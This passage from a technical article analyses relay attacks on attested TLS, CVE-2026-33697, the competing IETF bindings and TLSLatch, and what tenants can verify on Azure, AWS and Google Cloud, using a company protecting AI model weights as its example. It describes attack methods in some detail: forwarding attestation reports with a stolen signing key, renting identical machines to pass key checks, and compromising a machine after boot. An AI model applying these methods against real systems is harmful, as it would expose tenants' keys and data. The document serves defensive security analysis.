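| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated design |
| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An early version of the IETF draft |

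(The client is the side that opens the connection, here the tenant. The consortium is an industry group.)

The researchers tested each method against three goals of the same form. If a client accepts a piece of evidence on a connection with secret *x*, and a server produced that evidence on a connection with secret *y*, then *x* must equal *y*. The goals differ in which secret they mean:

- G1 uses the shared number from the key exchange.
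- G2 uses the client's handshake key, which depends on that number and both opening messages. It encrypts the client's Finished message.
- G3 uses the client's application key, which depends on the handshake up to the server's Finished message. It encrypts the data that the client wants to protect.

A protocol that meets G3 also meets G2, and one that meets G2 also meets G1. The relay above fails G1 because the machine produced the report on a connection with the shared number 17, but the company accepted it on a connection with the shared number 18.

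None of the seven methods met G3, so none tied the evidence to the application traffic. The researchers also devised their own binding, which changes the message containing the server's signature. It met G2 but not G3. Sardar (2026) had already written in a message to an IETF mailing list, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, that the methods tested up to then failed even G1.

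G3 is hard to meet during the handshake because the server sends the report before its signature and Finished message, and the application key depends on both. Sardar and his co-authors therefore doubt that any method confined to the handshake can meet G3 without breaking other properties of TLS.

It is less clear how much a tenant loses by stopping at G2. Sardar (2026), in *Binding Properties for draft-fossati-seat-expat*, argues that G2 isn't enough, because the server hasn't yet authenticated itself when the two sides derive the handshake key. But TLS derives the application key from the same shared number. An attacker who only forwards a genuine machine's key share can't calculate that number, so they can't read the application data either.

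Trail of Bits' review of Meta's system missed the relay attack. Sardar says this was because the review didn't use formal methods, an explanation he credits to a clarification from one of the firm's staff. A careful reviewer can check each comparison in the code and still miss an attack in which every comparison succeeds.

### CVE-2026-33697

The researchers reported the relay attack to a vendor on October 7, 2025. It became public as CVE-2026-33697 on March 26, 2026, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. (CVE numbers identify publicly known security flaws.) NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists only one affected product, Cocos AI, which runs AI workloads in confidential virtual machines. Versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 are affected on both AMD and Intel processors. The developers had redesigned Cocos AI's attested TLS in version 0.7.0, but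 the redesign kept the flaw. Their blog post, *TLS and TEEs*, acknowledges the attack and says that Meta's, Edgeless Systems' and the consortium's implementations are also vulnerable.

There was no patch when the CVE came out. NVD lists partial measures, such as keeping firmware up to date, checking every field of the report, and having both sides attest with certificates from a certificate authority. Other vendors responded over the following months.

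| Date in 2026 | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Confidential Computing Consortium | Archived its vulnerable prototype |
| July 23 | Authors of the first IETF draft | Withdrew it |
| July 29 | Edgeless Systems | Published an advisory on relay attacks against Contrast, scored 7.4 |
| August 16 | Cocos AI | Published two more advisories, both scored 9.1 |
| September 3–6 | Privasys, which makes attested TLS software | Published seven advisories and moved two libraries to attestation after the handshake |

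In September, Sardar and colleagues wrote that Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable.

One of the August advisories is probably more urgent for a tenant than the original CVE. On AMD processors, Cocos AI could accept evidence in which the report data was empty or missing. A verifier that accepts such evidence has no working check of the nonce or the key, so an attacker can reuse any genuine report about the approved software without stealing a key. Developers can fix this mistake without changing the protocol.

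Sardar and colleagues count 14 published entries against attestation during the handshake, but the total makes the problem look broader than it is. The original Cocos AI flaw accounts for three of the 14, because the vendor, the CVE database and the EU's security agency each listed it. Privasys published five for the same fault in five software packages. The entry with the highest score, from Edgeless Systems, is titled "Generated policies don't detect all image substitutions", which describes a problem with container rules, not with TLS.

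### How would an attacker get the signing key?

The attack in the CVE requires the attacker to have already extracted the machine's temporary signing key. NVD lists three ways to do this: physical access to the server, attacks on the processor's speculative execution, and side channels. This requirement is the main point of dispute. A TEE is supposed to keep such keys secret, and an attacker who can read its memory may be able to take the key to the weights directly.

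Sardar and colleagues answer that the signing key can leak even if the rest of the TEE is secure. Unlike the processor's attestation key, the signing key is usually generated by ordinary software inside the virtual machine, using the operating system's random numbers. If those numbers are predictable, or two machines start from the same random-number state, an attacker may be able to work out the signing key without touching the server. The processor will still sign the hash of a weak key. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return poor random values from one instruction while signalling success. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that any particular attested TLS product was affected.

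The certificate key may also exist outside the TEE from the start, because some operators generate it elsewhere and load it into the machine at run time. Anyone who breaks into the system that supplies it can then get a copy.

The disagreement came up in March 2026 at a meeting of SEAT, the IETF working group on attested connections. According to the minutes, IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, Ionuț Mihalcea of Arm asked why the analysis considered only a leak of this one key, when another might leak instead. Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems pointed out that a leaked private key doesn't necessarily compromise everything, and gave the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which the toy example uses, as a counter-example. Hannes Tschofenig suggested that the group write down what it assumes attackers can do.

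Rudy's point favours a stronger binding. An attacker who steals a signing key once can impersonate the machine from anywhere on the network for as long as the key remains in use, while one who steals the secret number behind a key share can read only that connection. The risk from a stolen signing key is greater for a service that keeps the same key for months than for a company that generates a new key pair inside the TEE at each start and uses it for a single key release, which leaves an attacker little time.

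#### Is confidential computing broken?

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarised press coverage that treated the finding as a threat to the whole technology. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objects that the researchers broke one way of tying evidence to a connection, and that the processors and their signed reports still work as designed. He is right, and the researchers also assume that the hardware is sound.

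Van Lare, a vice-president at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, recommends the design his company uses. The tenant attests each TEE first, gives a shared secret only to those that pass, and builds the encrypted connection from that secret. This avoids attestation during the TLS handshake. But the secret still has to reach the right TEE, so the tenant must encrypt it to a key named in the report, as in the key release described earlier. An attacker with the matching private key would get the secret. A genuine TEE in the attacker's own building, running the approved software, would also pass attestation and receive the secret, so Van Lare goes too far when he writes that diversion to another location "stops being possible".

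#### A stronger binding during the handshake

Some engineers think attestation can stay inside the handshake if the report data covers more of it. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, a successor to the withdrawn draft, propose a value that depends on both opening messages and the machine's public key. In simplified form:

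binder = F(F(0, hash of both opening messages), hash of the machine's public key)

F is a standard function that TLS also uses to derive keys. In the relay above, the opening messages between the company and the attacker contain the key shares 8 and 21, while those between the attacker and the machine contain 21 and 11. The binders therefore differ, and the company rejects the report even if the attacker has the signing key.

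Sardar and colleagues reply that the draft still doesn't prevent relays, because the binder contains no shared secret. All its inputs are public, so an attacker can calculate the binder for its own connection with the company. The attacker then has to get the genuine machine to sign a report containing that value. This could happen where the TLS software runs outside the TEE and passes values in for signing. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge this risk and require the TEE to check that the binder contains its own public key. This check stops an attacker who uses a different key, but not one who has copied the machine's signing key.

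If all the TLS software runs inside the TEE and refuses binders from outside, it is hard to see how the relay would succeed. So the answer seems to depend on both the formula and how developers divide the software. Sheffer and colleagues write that their design still needs formal validation.

### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar's preferred remedy is to finish the handshake first. Both ends can then derive a further secret value from the connection, called an exporter value in TLS. The machine includes this value in what it attests, and the company compares that value with its own. In a relay, the company's connection and the machine's connection have different exporter values, so the company rejects the forwarded report. Stealing the signing key doesn't help, as long as the attested software uses only exporter values from its own connections.

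*Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a protocol for this, using an existing TLS feature that lets either side prove a further identity on an open connection. The protocol carries the report inside that proof. Sheffer and Mihalcea co-wrote the paper, so some of the same engineers are working on both approaches.

With attestation after the handshake, a tenant can check a machine repeatedly by asking for new reports on the same connection. Sardar and colleagues argue that most uses need repeated checks, so developers will have to support this method anyway, and a second mechanism inside the handshake only adds complexity. Attestation inside the handshake, however, can be left entirely to TLS software. Sheffer and colleagues point out that applications then need no changes, and that each side knows the other's state as soon as the connection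 opens. With attestation afterwards, something has to stop the application from sending secrets over the open connection before attestation succeeds.

Repeated checks also leave a gap. At the March meeting, Jonathan Hoyland reported that he had found no link between successive proofs in his own formal analysis of the TLS feature. Each proof shows that its sender shares the connection's secrets, but not that the same device sent both. Sardar answered that measurements taken while the machine runs should supply the link, although the ProVerif model currently treats those measurements as constants.

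### TLSLatch

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, describe a different remedy, TLSLatch, which attests the key share itself and leaves TLS and the application unchanged. They start by considering which private key an attacker would have to copy to receive a tenant's data on an ordinary computer, and how long that copy would remain useful.

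| Design | Private key to copy | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS with a self-signed certificate | TLS signing key | Until the operator renews it |
| RA-TLS with a certificate authority | TLS signing key | As long as the key is in service |
| Alibaba Cloud's confidential AI service | The machine's key for setting up sessions | Until the operator renews it |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Key for decrypting requests | Until the operator renews it |
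| TLS+RA, a research design that changes the TLS software | Secret number behind the key share | One connection |
| TLSLatch | Secret number behind the key share | One connection |

In the row with the certificate authority, the report ties the data's protection to the same key that authenticates the service. Anyone who steals that key passes both checks, so attestation adds little protection against them. Gu and colleagues recommend keeping the two roles separate.

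TLSLatch consists of a program on each side of the connection. The one inside the confidential virtual machine watches the machine's network traffic. When the machine sends a key share, the program confirms that it came from an active local connection, then requests a report with this value in the report data:

hash(server role, type of key exchange, key share)

It never attests a key share supplied by someone else. Otherwise, an attacker could submit the key share 21 and get a genuine report on it.

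The program on the tenant's side lets the opening message through, then holds back everything else the tenant's computer tries to send. The cloud machine can send its part of the handshake without waiting for these messages, so the tenant can check the report in the meantime. If the report covers the key share that the tenant received, the program releases the messages and stops intercepting traffic. Otherwise, it drops the messages.

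In the toy relay, the attacker could forward the machine's report on 11, but the company received 21, so it would reject the report. If the attacker forwarded 11 instead of 21, the report would pass, but the attacker couldn't read the company's data without knowing the secret number behind 11. The binding uses only public values, which weighs against the view that a binding must contain a shared secret. It works because the attested program confirms only key shares from its own machine.

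#### Assumptions and overhead

Gu and colleagues prove that an attacker who holds only the service's certificate key can't use it to read a request. The attacker's chance of recovering a random ℓ-bit secret is at most 2⁻ℓ, the chance of guessing it, plus a negligible amount. The proof assumes that the attacker can't forge reports, that the approved kernel and TLS software keep the secret number inside the TEE, and that every connection does a full TLS handshake, with session resumption turned off. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who runs an accepted TEE and can read its data, so diversion remains possible.

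The prototype ran on a confidential virtual machine with a processor from the Chinese maker Hygon, and its clients ran on three operating systems. The table compares the prototype with ordinary TLS.

| Client | Time for a 1 KB request | Extra time for a 64 MB transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 6.09 ms | 4.6% |
| Windows | 13.04 ms | 1.7% |
| macOS | 10.53 ms | 0.4% |

TLSLatch added 2.89 to 5.84 ms to the small request. Producing the report took 3.37 ms on average, and most of the added time occurs once per connection, so large transfers hardly slow down. TLS+RA took almost exactly as long as TLSLatch on Linux, at 6.10 ms. Alibaba Cloud's design handled small requests faster because it reuses a key from an earlier exchange, but TLSLatch finished the 64 MB transfers in 44% to 82% less time.

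The machine produces its reports one at a time, which would limit a busy service. With 64 simultaneous connections, TLSLatch handled about 271 requests a second. A batch mode, which covers many connections with one report, handled 2,894, or 94% of the rate of ordinary TLS. But in batch mode, the tenant sends its data before getting confirmation, which comes more than four seconds later, on average, for the oldest connection in a batch. That may suit a user who wants to audit a provider, but not a company releasing the key to its weights, which needs confirmation first. For that company, a delay of a few milliseconds at start-up is negligible, though it would need a version tested on AMD or Intel processors.

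### The state of the IETF standard

The IETF set up SEAT to write a standard for attested TLS. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, requires fresh evidence for each connection and calls for formal analysis as the standard is written. It also forbids changes to existing TLS messages or to how TLS derives keys. This seems to rule out the binding that Sardar and his co-authors devised to reach G2, because it changes an existing message.

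At the March meeting, Sardar objected that Sheffer's draft, too, broke the charter by changing how keys are derived. The draft's August version calculates its binder separately from the TLS keys. *SEAT Architecture*, a July presentation by Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, treats both approaches as compatible with the charter because neither changes TLS itself. One takes a copy of the handshake's hash, and the other takes a copy of the exporter secret.

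The chairs of the IETF's SEAT group decided that the group would first adopt a document on use cases and then compare the proposed protocols against it. By October 2026, that was the only document the group had adopted, according to the IETF's list of SEAT documents. Both protocols had new versions in September but were still individual proposals. A company that builds attested TLS now has to choose a binding without a standard to follow.

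## How much can a tenant verify on the large clouds?

On a large cloud, the provider decides which parts of AMD's or Intel's attestation design a tenant can use. It supplies the virtual firmware, chooses which launch features to offer, and may put its own software between the tenant and the chip. A tenant can therefore carry out every check correctly and still rely on a measurement that only the provider can explain.

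Eisoldt and colleagues studied this in early 2025 on the three market leaders: AWS, with 31% of the market, Microsoft's Azure, with 20%, and Google Cloud, with 12%. They examined five products. Three were the confidential virtual machines that each cloud offers on AMD processors, and the others were Google's version on Intel processors and an Azure service that runs containers inside AMD confidential virtual machines. They treated the provider as an adversary that controls all the software outside the TEE, and they trusted the chip makers completely. Their questions fall into three groups:

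- **Identity:** Which hardware key signs the evidence, and can the tenant tell its own machine from somebody else's?
- **Measurements:** What does the evidence cover at launch and afterwards? Can the tenant reproduce the values, and can it add data of its own, such as a nonce?
- **Trusted computing base:** Which components can the tenant verify or replace, which does it have to take on trust, and who supplies them?

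Every product still required the tenant to trust the provider, because the TEE contained closed software from the provider, the chip's evidence left out part of the tenant's software, or both.

An earlier study, *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing* by Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg, reached much the same result with a simpler scale of five attestation levels. Level 0 means no attestation. At level 1, the tenant knows that it has a genuine, up-to-date TEE. Level 2 adds the firmware, level 3 the kernel, and level 4 the rest of the operating system and the applications. In its tests of AMD machines on March 26, 2024, all three clouds reached level 4 for a tenant who trusted the provider. For a tenant who didn't, AWS reached level 2, Google level 1 and Azure level 0.

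The clouds have changed since both studies, though less than their announcements might suggest.

### Azure

The tenant's operating system on an Azure confidential virtual machine can't reach AMD's secure processor. Microsoft's paravisor, a software layer that runs inside the virtual machine with more privileges than the operating system, handles requests to the processor and provides the vTPM. Eisoldt and colleagues found that the paravisor requested one attestation report while the machine was starting, stored it in the vTPM and gave the tenant that copy. The tenant couldn't include a nonce, so it couldn't tell a current report from an old one. The paravisor and the firmware were also closed source, so nobody outside Microsoft could work out what the launch digest should be.

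Microsoft still uses this design on both AMD and Intel processors, and says it gives Linux and Windows machines the same interface on either. The chip's report contains a measurement of the paravisor and authenticates the vTPM's public key, and the vTPM then signs its measurements of the operating system. Azure also issues a certificate for the vTPM's key. Eisoldt and colleagues checked that certificate against a key on an Azure help page, but they found little documentation of the certificate authority and no explanation of how Azure generates the vTPM's key.

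The finding about old reports no longer holds. Microsoft's documentation now lists a 64-byte field for the tenant's own data. In a proposed change to snpguest, an open-source tool for requesting AMD reports, hyperfinitism (2025) sets out how to use it:

1. The tenant's software writes a nonce into a particular slot in the vTPM.
2. The paravisor notices and composes a short document, the runtime claims, which contains the nonce, the vTPM's public key and some of the machine's settings.
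3. The paravisor hashes this document and requests a report with the hash in the report data.
4. The secure processor signs the report.
5. The tenant's software reads the report and the claims from another slot.

The verifier has to hash the claims, compare the result with the report data, and then look for its nonce in the claims. A verifier that looks for the nonce in the report data itself will reject genuine reports. Nobody could have computed the hash before the verifier chose the nonce, so the tenant doesn't need to trust Microsoft to know that the report is new. This moves Azure's AMD machines from level 0 to level 1 by the standard of Scopelliti and colleagues.

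This doesn't let tenants verify any more, because the paravisor still writes the claims. A malicious paravisor could put an attacker's vTPM key in the claims, and the chip would still sign their hash. A tenant can rule this out only by finding out what the paravisor's code does.

#### The open-source paravisor

Microsoft has published the source code of OpenHCL, a newer paravisor. Azure's Intel confidential VMs are the first of Azure's confidential products to use it, according to simranparkhe (2026) in *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs*. They became generally available on February 26, 2026, in two regions, both in the western United States.

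To benefit fully from OpenHCL's published code, a tenant has to rebuild it and get the same measurement that appears in the tenant's attestation reports. This may not be possible yet. In February 2026, namancse (2026) was working on reproducible builds of OpenHCL's Linux kernel, and a code change from April by will-j-wright (2026) refers to an automated process for reproducible builds of OpenHCL. Neither shows that a tenant can reproduce the measurement of the version that Azure runs. Until a tenant can do that, it has to trust Microsoft's word that Azure runs the published code.

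Azure's AMD machines seem to be further behind. Microsoft says it is still working on OpenHCL's performance and debugging for AMD, but doesn't announce that the AMD machines have switched to it. A tenant using one should assume that the 2025 finding about closed software still applies.

In *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample*, a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, Suzaki (2026) compared the three large clouds and a Japanese one, Sakura. In the tests, all four run-time measurement registers on Azure's Intel machines contained zeros. Intel's evidence therefore covered only the launch, and the tenant had to rely on the vTPM for the kernel and everything after it. Azure also didn't supply the event log that explains the registers' contents. Suzaki gave the talk 25 days before the Intel machines left preview, so the released version may behave differently.

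Suzaki also noticed that Azure's AMD reports show privilege level 0, even though Microsoft has written that the operating system runs at level 2. The talk doesn't explain the difference. The paravisor probably runs at level 0 and requests the report. If so, the report is correct, but a tenant would be wrong to read the field as the level of its own software.

#### Containers on Azure

Azure's container service gives the tenant more direct evidence, because a container with enough privileges can request a report from the chip without going through a vTPM. The tenant writes a policy that lists the permitted layers of each container image, the commands that may run and the environment variables. The report's host data field contains a hash of this policy. The guest agent inside the machine blocks any container that doesn't match the policy.

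Microsoft supplies the guest agent and the small operating system around it, and in early 2025 both were closed source. The tenant could confirm that the machine had received the right policy, but had to trust that Microsoft's guest agent enforced it.

### AWS

On AWS's AMD machines, the operating system can request a report directly from the secure processor and include a nonce. The launch measurement covers the virtual firmware, and AWS publishes that firmware's source code with a reproducible build. Scopelliti and colleagues confirmed that a real report contained the measurement they had computed from the source. No other product in the 2025 study let tenants reproduce the launch measurement. Eisoldt and colleagues wrote that the secure processor signs these reports with a VLEK, the key that AMD issues for one provider's servers. According to AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD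 SEV-SNP*, it signs them with the chip's own VCEK instead if the tenant rents the whole physical server.

However, the launch digest doesn't cover anything loaded after the firmware. AWS doesn't let tenants supply their own firmware or an identity block, so a tenant can't use measured direct boot to include the kernel in the digest. Any two customers with the same firmware and the same number and type of virtual processors therefore get the same digest.

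If the company with the AI model lets its key server accept an AMD report from AWS as sufficient evidence, an attacker can rent the same type of machine, install a program that steals keys and get a report that passes every check, including the measurement. The server then encrypts the key to the model's weights so that the attacker can decrypt it. Scopelliti and colleagues describe a similar attack with a malicious operating system on genuine firmware, and judge that attesting only the firmware gives the tenant practically no more security than no attestation.

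On AWS, a tenant can configure Secure Boot with its own keys, so the machine loads only software the tenant has signed. But the firmware reads this setting after the secure processor has finished measuring. Eisoldt and colleagues changed the setting and saw no difference in the report, so a remote verifier can't tell whether Secure Boot is on.

#### Measuring the whole image

The service that AWS announced in September 2025 fills this gap with evidence from AWS itself. The tenant first builds an "attestable image" and gets a set of reference values from the build. According to AWS's *Attestable AMIs*, these values cover the whole image, including the applications. After the machine starts, AWS's vTPM, NitroTPM, produces an attestation document that the tenant can compare with the reference values.

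This removes one of the two obstacles that Eisoldt and colleagues described. In their tests, an AWS tool modified every imported image before launch, and the tenant couldn't download the modified copy to compute a reference value from it. Now the tenant has the value from the start. The other obstacle remains, because NitroTPM runs outside the confidential virtual machine and AWS's hypervisor signs its attestation document.

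Of the registers in the document, AWS recommends that tenants check register 4, which identifies the program that starts the operating system, and register 12, which identifies that program's command line. The program contains the hashes of everything it is allowed to load next, so its hash is enough to identify the rest. These register values change with every release. A tenant can instead check register 7, which identifies the Secure Boot policy, and keep the same rule through many updates. But old images with the same signing certificate then continue to pass, including any with known flaws, until the tenant replaces the certificate.

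Registers 0 and 1, which would normally identify the first boot code, always contain constants because AWS controls that code and wants to update it without breaking its customers' rules. On an AMD machine, the secure processor measures this code, so a tenant could request both AMD's report and AWS's attestation document and put the same public key in each. AMD's report would then cover the firmware, but the tenant would still rely on AWS for evidence about the operating system and the serving software, which matter more to a model owner who wants to exclude AWS.

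### When the provider makes the hardware and signs the report

AWS Nitro Enclaves are the most complete example of this arrangement. An enclave is a small isolated virtual machine that a tenant splits off from a machine it already rents. AWS's hypervisor and a security chip that AWS designs isolate the enclave, so it needs no special features in the main processor and can run on Arm as well as on Intel and AMD. AWS makes the protective hardware, operates it and signs the evidence about it, so Eisoldt and colleagues excluded enclaves from their study.

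The evidence from enclaves covers more software than the evidence from any AMD machine in the study. One measurement identifies the whole image file, another the kernel and early start-up files, and a third the tenant's application. Others identify the rented machine the enclave belongs to, the access role assigned to that machine, and the certificate used to sign the image. The tenant gets the expected values when it builds the image. In Suzaki's test, the three software measurements, the nonce and a short test message in the document all matched.

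As with the NitroTPM document, the signature protects a tenant against intruders in its cloud account and against its own administrators, but not against AWS. AWS could sign a document about an enclave that doesn't exist, or alter the hypervisor to read a real enclave's memory, and the signature would look the same in either case.

A tenant on an AMD machine also depends on one company's signature. But AMD doesn't run the data centre or store the tenant's data, so the provider would need AMD's help or a secret from AMD's chips to forge evidence this way. With an enclave, a single company can forge the evidence without outside help, and a court or government would need to order only that company to do so.

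AWS (2026) offers other reasons to believe its promises. The security firm NCC reviewed AWS's design in 2023, and in 2026 AWS launched the Nitro Isolation Engine, whose isolation of virtual machines it has formally verified with a mathematical proof about the code. This is substantial evidence against mistakes but weaker evidence against deception, because the proof applies to one particular program and the tenant has only AWS's word that its machine runs that program.

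The certificate rules also favour AWS. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document*, written for tenants who build their own verifiers, says the root certificate is valid for 30 years and tells tenants to turn off the check for revoked certificates. A verifier built this way wouldn't use a revocation list to detect that AWS had withdrawn a certificate. NitroTPM documents and enclaves share this root.

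### Google Cloud

Google Cloud gives tenants direct access to the chip's evidence on both AMD and Intel machines and lets them include a nonce. The weak point in 2025 was the firmware, which was closed source, so tenants could compare its measurement only with values Google supplied.

Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* explains how to retrieve a launch endorsement, a file of expected measurements that Google has signed. This is an improvement on March 2024, when Scopelliti and colleagues could find no such measurements for Google's firmware. A valid endorsement rules out an intruder having replaced the firmware, but it still doesn't show what the genuine firmware does. Google bases the firmware on an open-source project, but that project's code doesn't include Google's changes.

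The choice of processor matters a lot here because only Intel's hardware holds the measurements of the later stages of start-up. On AMD machines, Google's vTPM holds them, and a key server that checked only the AMD report would be open to the same attack as on AWS. On Intel machines, tenants' programs can also add their own measurements to the last run-time register, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*. In Suzaki's test, the first three registers held values and the last was still empty.

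The company could therefore work out the values for its own kernel and start-up files and compare them with evidence signed by Intel's hardware. This was the only product in the 2025 study whose launch evidence could distinguish one tenant's machine from another's.

Google's firmware makes the first of these later measurements, though, and a malicious version could load a modified kernel while recording the hash of the approved one. The registers would then contain the values the company expects. The company therefore still has to trust Google, but only for one piece of software, whose measurement Google has signed. Among the products that Eisoldt and colleagues examined, this product comes closest to what a model owner needs. Azure's Intel machines could come closer if Microsoft completes the reproducible builds and fills the empty registers.

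Google's documentation also mentions two practical problems. All the virtual machines on a server share AMD's secure processor, and the host can limit how often each one uses it, which could delay a service that requests a new report for every connection. GPU attestation also sometimes fails because the measurement at index 9 doesn't match. Restarting from inside the virtual machine doesn't fix this, but stopping the machine completely and starting it again does. A strict key server will rightly refuse the key when this happens, and the company is better off restarting the machine this way than adding an exception for that measurement.

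### Different settings on the same chips

Suzaki mainly complains that each provider changes the interface and the results to suit its own security policy, even when the processors are identical. For example, Azure lets tenants switch Secure Boot on or off at any time, Google fixes the choice when the tenant creates the machine, and Sakura doesn't offer Secure Boot on confidential virtual machines. AWS requires tenants to set up their own keys, which Suzaki found difficult. On all four clouds, the processor's report omits the Secure Boot setting.

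The clouds also differ in how they treat the vTPM. Suzaki created signing keys in each cloud's vTPM and restarted the machines. The keys survived on the three large clouds but not on Sakura, where the vTPM starts afresh each time. Persistent keys are convenient, but the provider has to store them while the machine is off, and Suzaki could not determine how well it protects them. On Azure, a tenant that restricts access to the vTPM may also block its own attestation tools, because they get the chip's report from the vTPM.

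A tenant that moves between clouds therefore has to work out again which part of its software each piece of evidence covers, rather than simply reusing its verifier and rules.

Sakura also shows that AMD's design allows more than AWS and Google offer. Its operating system runs at privilege level 2, which leaves a more powerful level free for a vTPM inside the confidential virtual machine, where the chip can measure it. Scopelliti and colleagues suggest that a tenant could also get around the large clouds' restrictions by starting the confidential virtual machine on its own premises, with firmware and a kernel of its choice, and then moving it to the cloud while it is running. AMD and Intel support such moves, but none of the three clouds did in 2024, and the tenant would need suitable hardware of its own.

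The provider can also get into the machine through its own helper programs, which standard images often contain. Azure's Linux agent, for example, can install packages and change who is allowed to log in. A perfect measurement of such an image shows that the helper is present and unmodified. A model owner should remove the helper or restrict what it accepts.

### Letting the provider check its own machines

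Microsoft and Google also offer services that check the reports, so the tenant doesn't have to write a verifier. The results work directly with each provider's own key storage systems. The drawback is that the provider is then checking its own machines.

Microsoft Azure Attestation checks evidence from the vTPM against rules that the tenant can write, then returns a signed token. The service runs in an SGX enclave, and its certificate includes an Intel quote, so a tenant can check that the token comes from a genuine enclave. This limits what an individual Microsoft employee could do to the service. But the service's code was closed when Eisoldt and colleagues examined it, and a tenant could compare the enclave's measurement only with a value from Microsoft. They also found that the tenant's nonce went into the token but not into the AMD report. A tenant could therefore confirm that the service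 had reached its verdict recently, but the evidence behind it could have been old.

With Google Cloud Attestation, Google makes more of the decisions itself. It collects certificates from the chip makers, keeps its own reference values and rules for each kind of machine, and issues a token with the results. The tenant can apply its own policy to the facts in the token. In its instructions, Google recommends the service to tenants only "if your trust model allows it", and names open-source tools for those who would rather check the evidence themselves.

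AWS has no separate attestation service for this purpose. Its key management service compares the NitroTPM document with the tenant's reference values, as AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes, and encrypts its reply with the public key in the document. The exchange resembles the key release described earlier, except that AWS measures the machine, checks the measurement and holds the key.

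If a court ordered a provider to copy a customer's weights, the provider could start an altered machine and have its own verification service approve it. The customer would have no other result to compare with that approval. The provider's service is more useful against an intruder who controls the physical servers but hasn't broken into the verification service.

Switching to another verifier solves only part of this problem. Microsoft lets tenants on Azure's Intel machines use Intel's verification service for what it calls "operator independent attestation". Intel has no reason to hide problems for Microsoft, but if the reference value for the paravisor comes from Microsoft, Intel's service can confirm only that the machine is running the paravisor Microsoft specified. According to Scopelliti and colleagues, companies that sell managed confidential computing on top of the large clouds have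 the same limitation. They can make attestation much easier, but they add another party to trust and can't verify anything the cloud doesn't expose.

### Why providers keep a role, and who can accept it

Eisoldt and colleagues suggest three causes. Governments may press providers to preserve government access to customers' data. Under the US CLOUD Act, for example, the government can compel a provider to disclose data on its servers wherever they are. Some customers can't supply components such as virtual firmware, for technical reasons or for lack of staff, so the provider supplies them. And some customers don't want protection from the provider.

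The legal explanation is the most worrying but has the least support, since Scopelliti and colleagues cite no case in which it shaped a product. The practical explanation fits the providers' documents better. Microsoft wants one interface for all its machines, AWS wants to update its early boot code safely, and Google wants to update firmware without disrupting its customers' checks. In each case the provider makes maintenance easier by keeping control of something the tenant would like to verify. Scopelliti and colleagues add that most customers want ease of use and "one-click compliance", which gives providers little commercial reason to offer more.

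Some tenants can reasonably accept the result. Suppose two rival drug companies want to train a model on their combined trial data. Each fears that the other will see its records, but neither has much to fear from the cloud provider, which sells to both and doesn't make drugs. They need evidence that the agreed program is running and that neither company has changed it, and a signature from the provider gives them that evidence. Banks that look for money laundering across their combined records are in a similar position.

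A tenant who mainly fears a rogue administrator or a remote intruder also benefits from these products. The hardware stops an ordinary hypervisor from reading the machine's memory, so an attacker would also have to subvert the provider's firmware, paravisor or signing system. Scopelliti and colleagues describe the products as a useful additional layer of defence, which seems right. Eisoldt and colleagues go too far when they write that, strictly speaking, the provider's continuing role makes the products superfluous.

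Others can't accept it. The German body gematik, which sets requirements for digital health services, demands technical measures that prevent infrastructure providers from profiling users or reaching cryptographic keys. The providers' promises don't meet that requirement. A model owner who fears that a provider might copy the model's weights, or be ordered to, has the same problem on all three clouds.

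The table shows the position in late 2026. The entry for Azure's containers rests on the 2025 study.

| Product | What the chip maker's hardware vouches for | What the tenant can compare with its own values | What still depends on the provider | Change since early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, AMD | Paravisor and firmware | Operating system, through the vTPM | Paravisor, apparently still closed | Reports can include a nonce |
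| Azure, Intel | Paravisor and firmware | Operating system, through the vTPM | Paravisor, until tenants can reproduce its measurement | Out of preview, with an open-source paravisor |
| Azure containers, AMD | Microsoft's small operating system and the hash of the tenant's policy | The policy | The guest agent that enforces the policy | Not known |
| AWS, AMD | Firmware | Firmware; whole image, through NitroTPM | NitroTPM and the hypervisor that signs its document | Attestable images |
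| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Nothing independent of AWS | Whole enclave image | Hardware, hypervisor and signature | Formally verified isolation for the Nitro hypervisor |
| Google Cloud, AMD | Firmware | Later software, through the vTPM | Closed firmware and the vTPM | No important change |
| Google Cloud, Intel | Firmware, kernel and start-up files | Kernel, start-up files and the tenant's own additions | Closed firmware, which makes the first later measurements | No important change |

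## Does the report still describe the machine after it has started?

AMD's launch digest covers the memory that the secure processor measured before the virtual machine first ran. The digest does not change when the machine later mounts disks, downloads files, installs updates or accepts requests from strangers. *Vordr* (Koirala, Vuong and colleagues, 2026) says that current attestation frameworks for confidential virtual machines mainly guarantee the state at boot, even though these machines increasingly run public services such as language models.

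Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. For the company with the AI model, it might look like this:

- **09:00.** The model server starts, its report passes and the key server releases the key to the weights.
- **09:10.** An attacker sends a malformed request, exploits a bug in the serving software and gains control inside the virtual machine.
- **09:20.** The company sends a new nonce and requests a second report.

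The second report passes too. Its signature and nonce are new, but its digest still dates from the launch. If the machine also keeps a protected log of the program files it runs, the result depends on what the attacker did at 09:10.

| Attacker's action | Second report alone | Second report and log |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads a program and runs it | Passes | The log contains an unknown file |
| Takes over the serving program in memory and runs nothing else | Passes | Passes |
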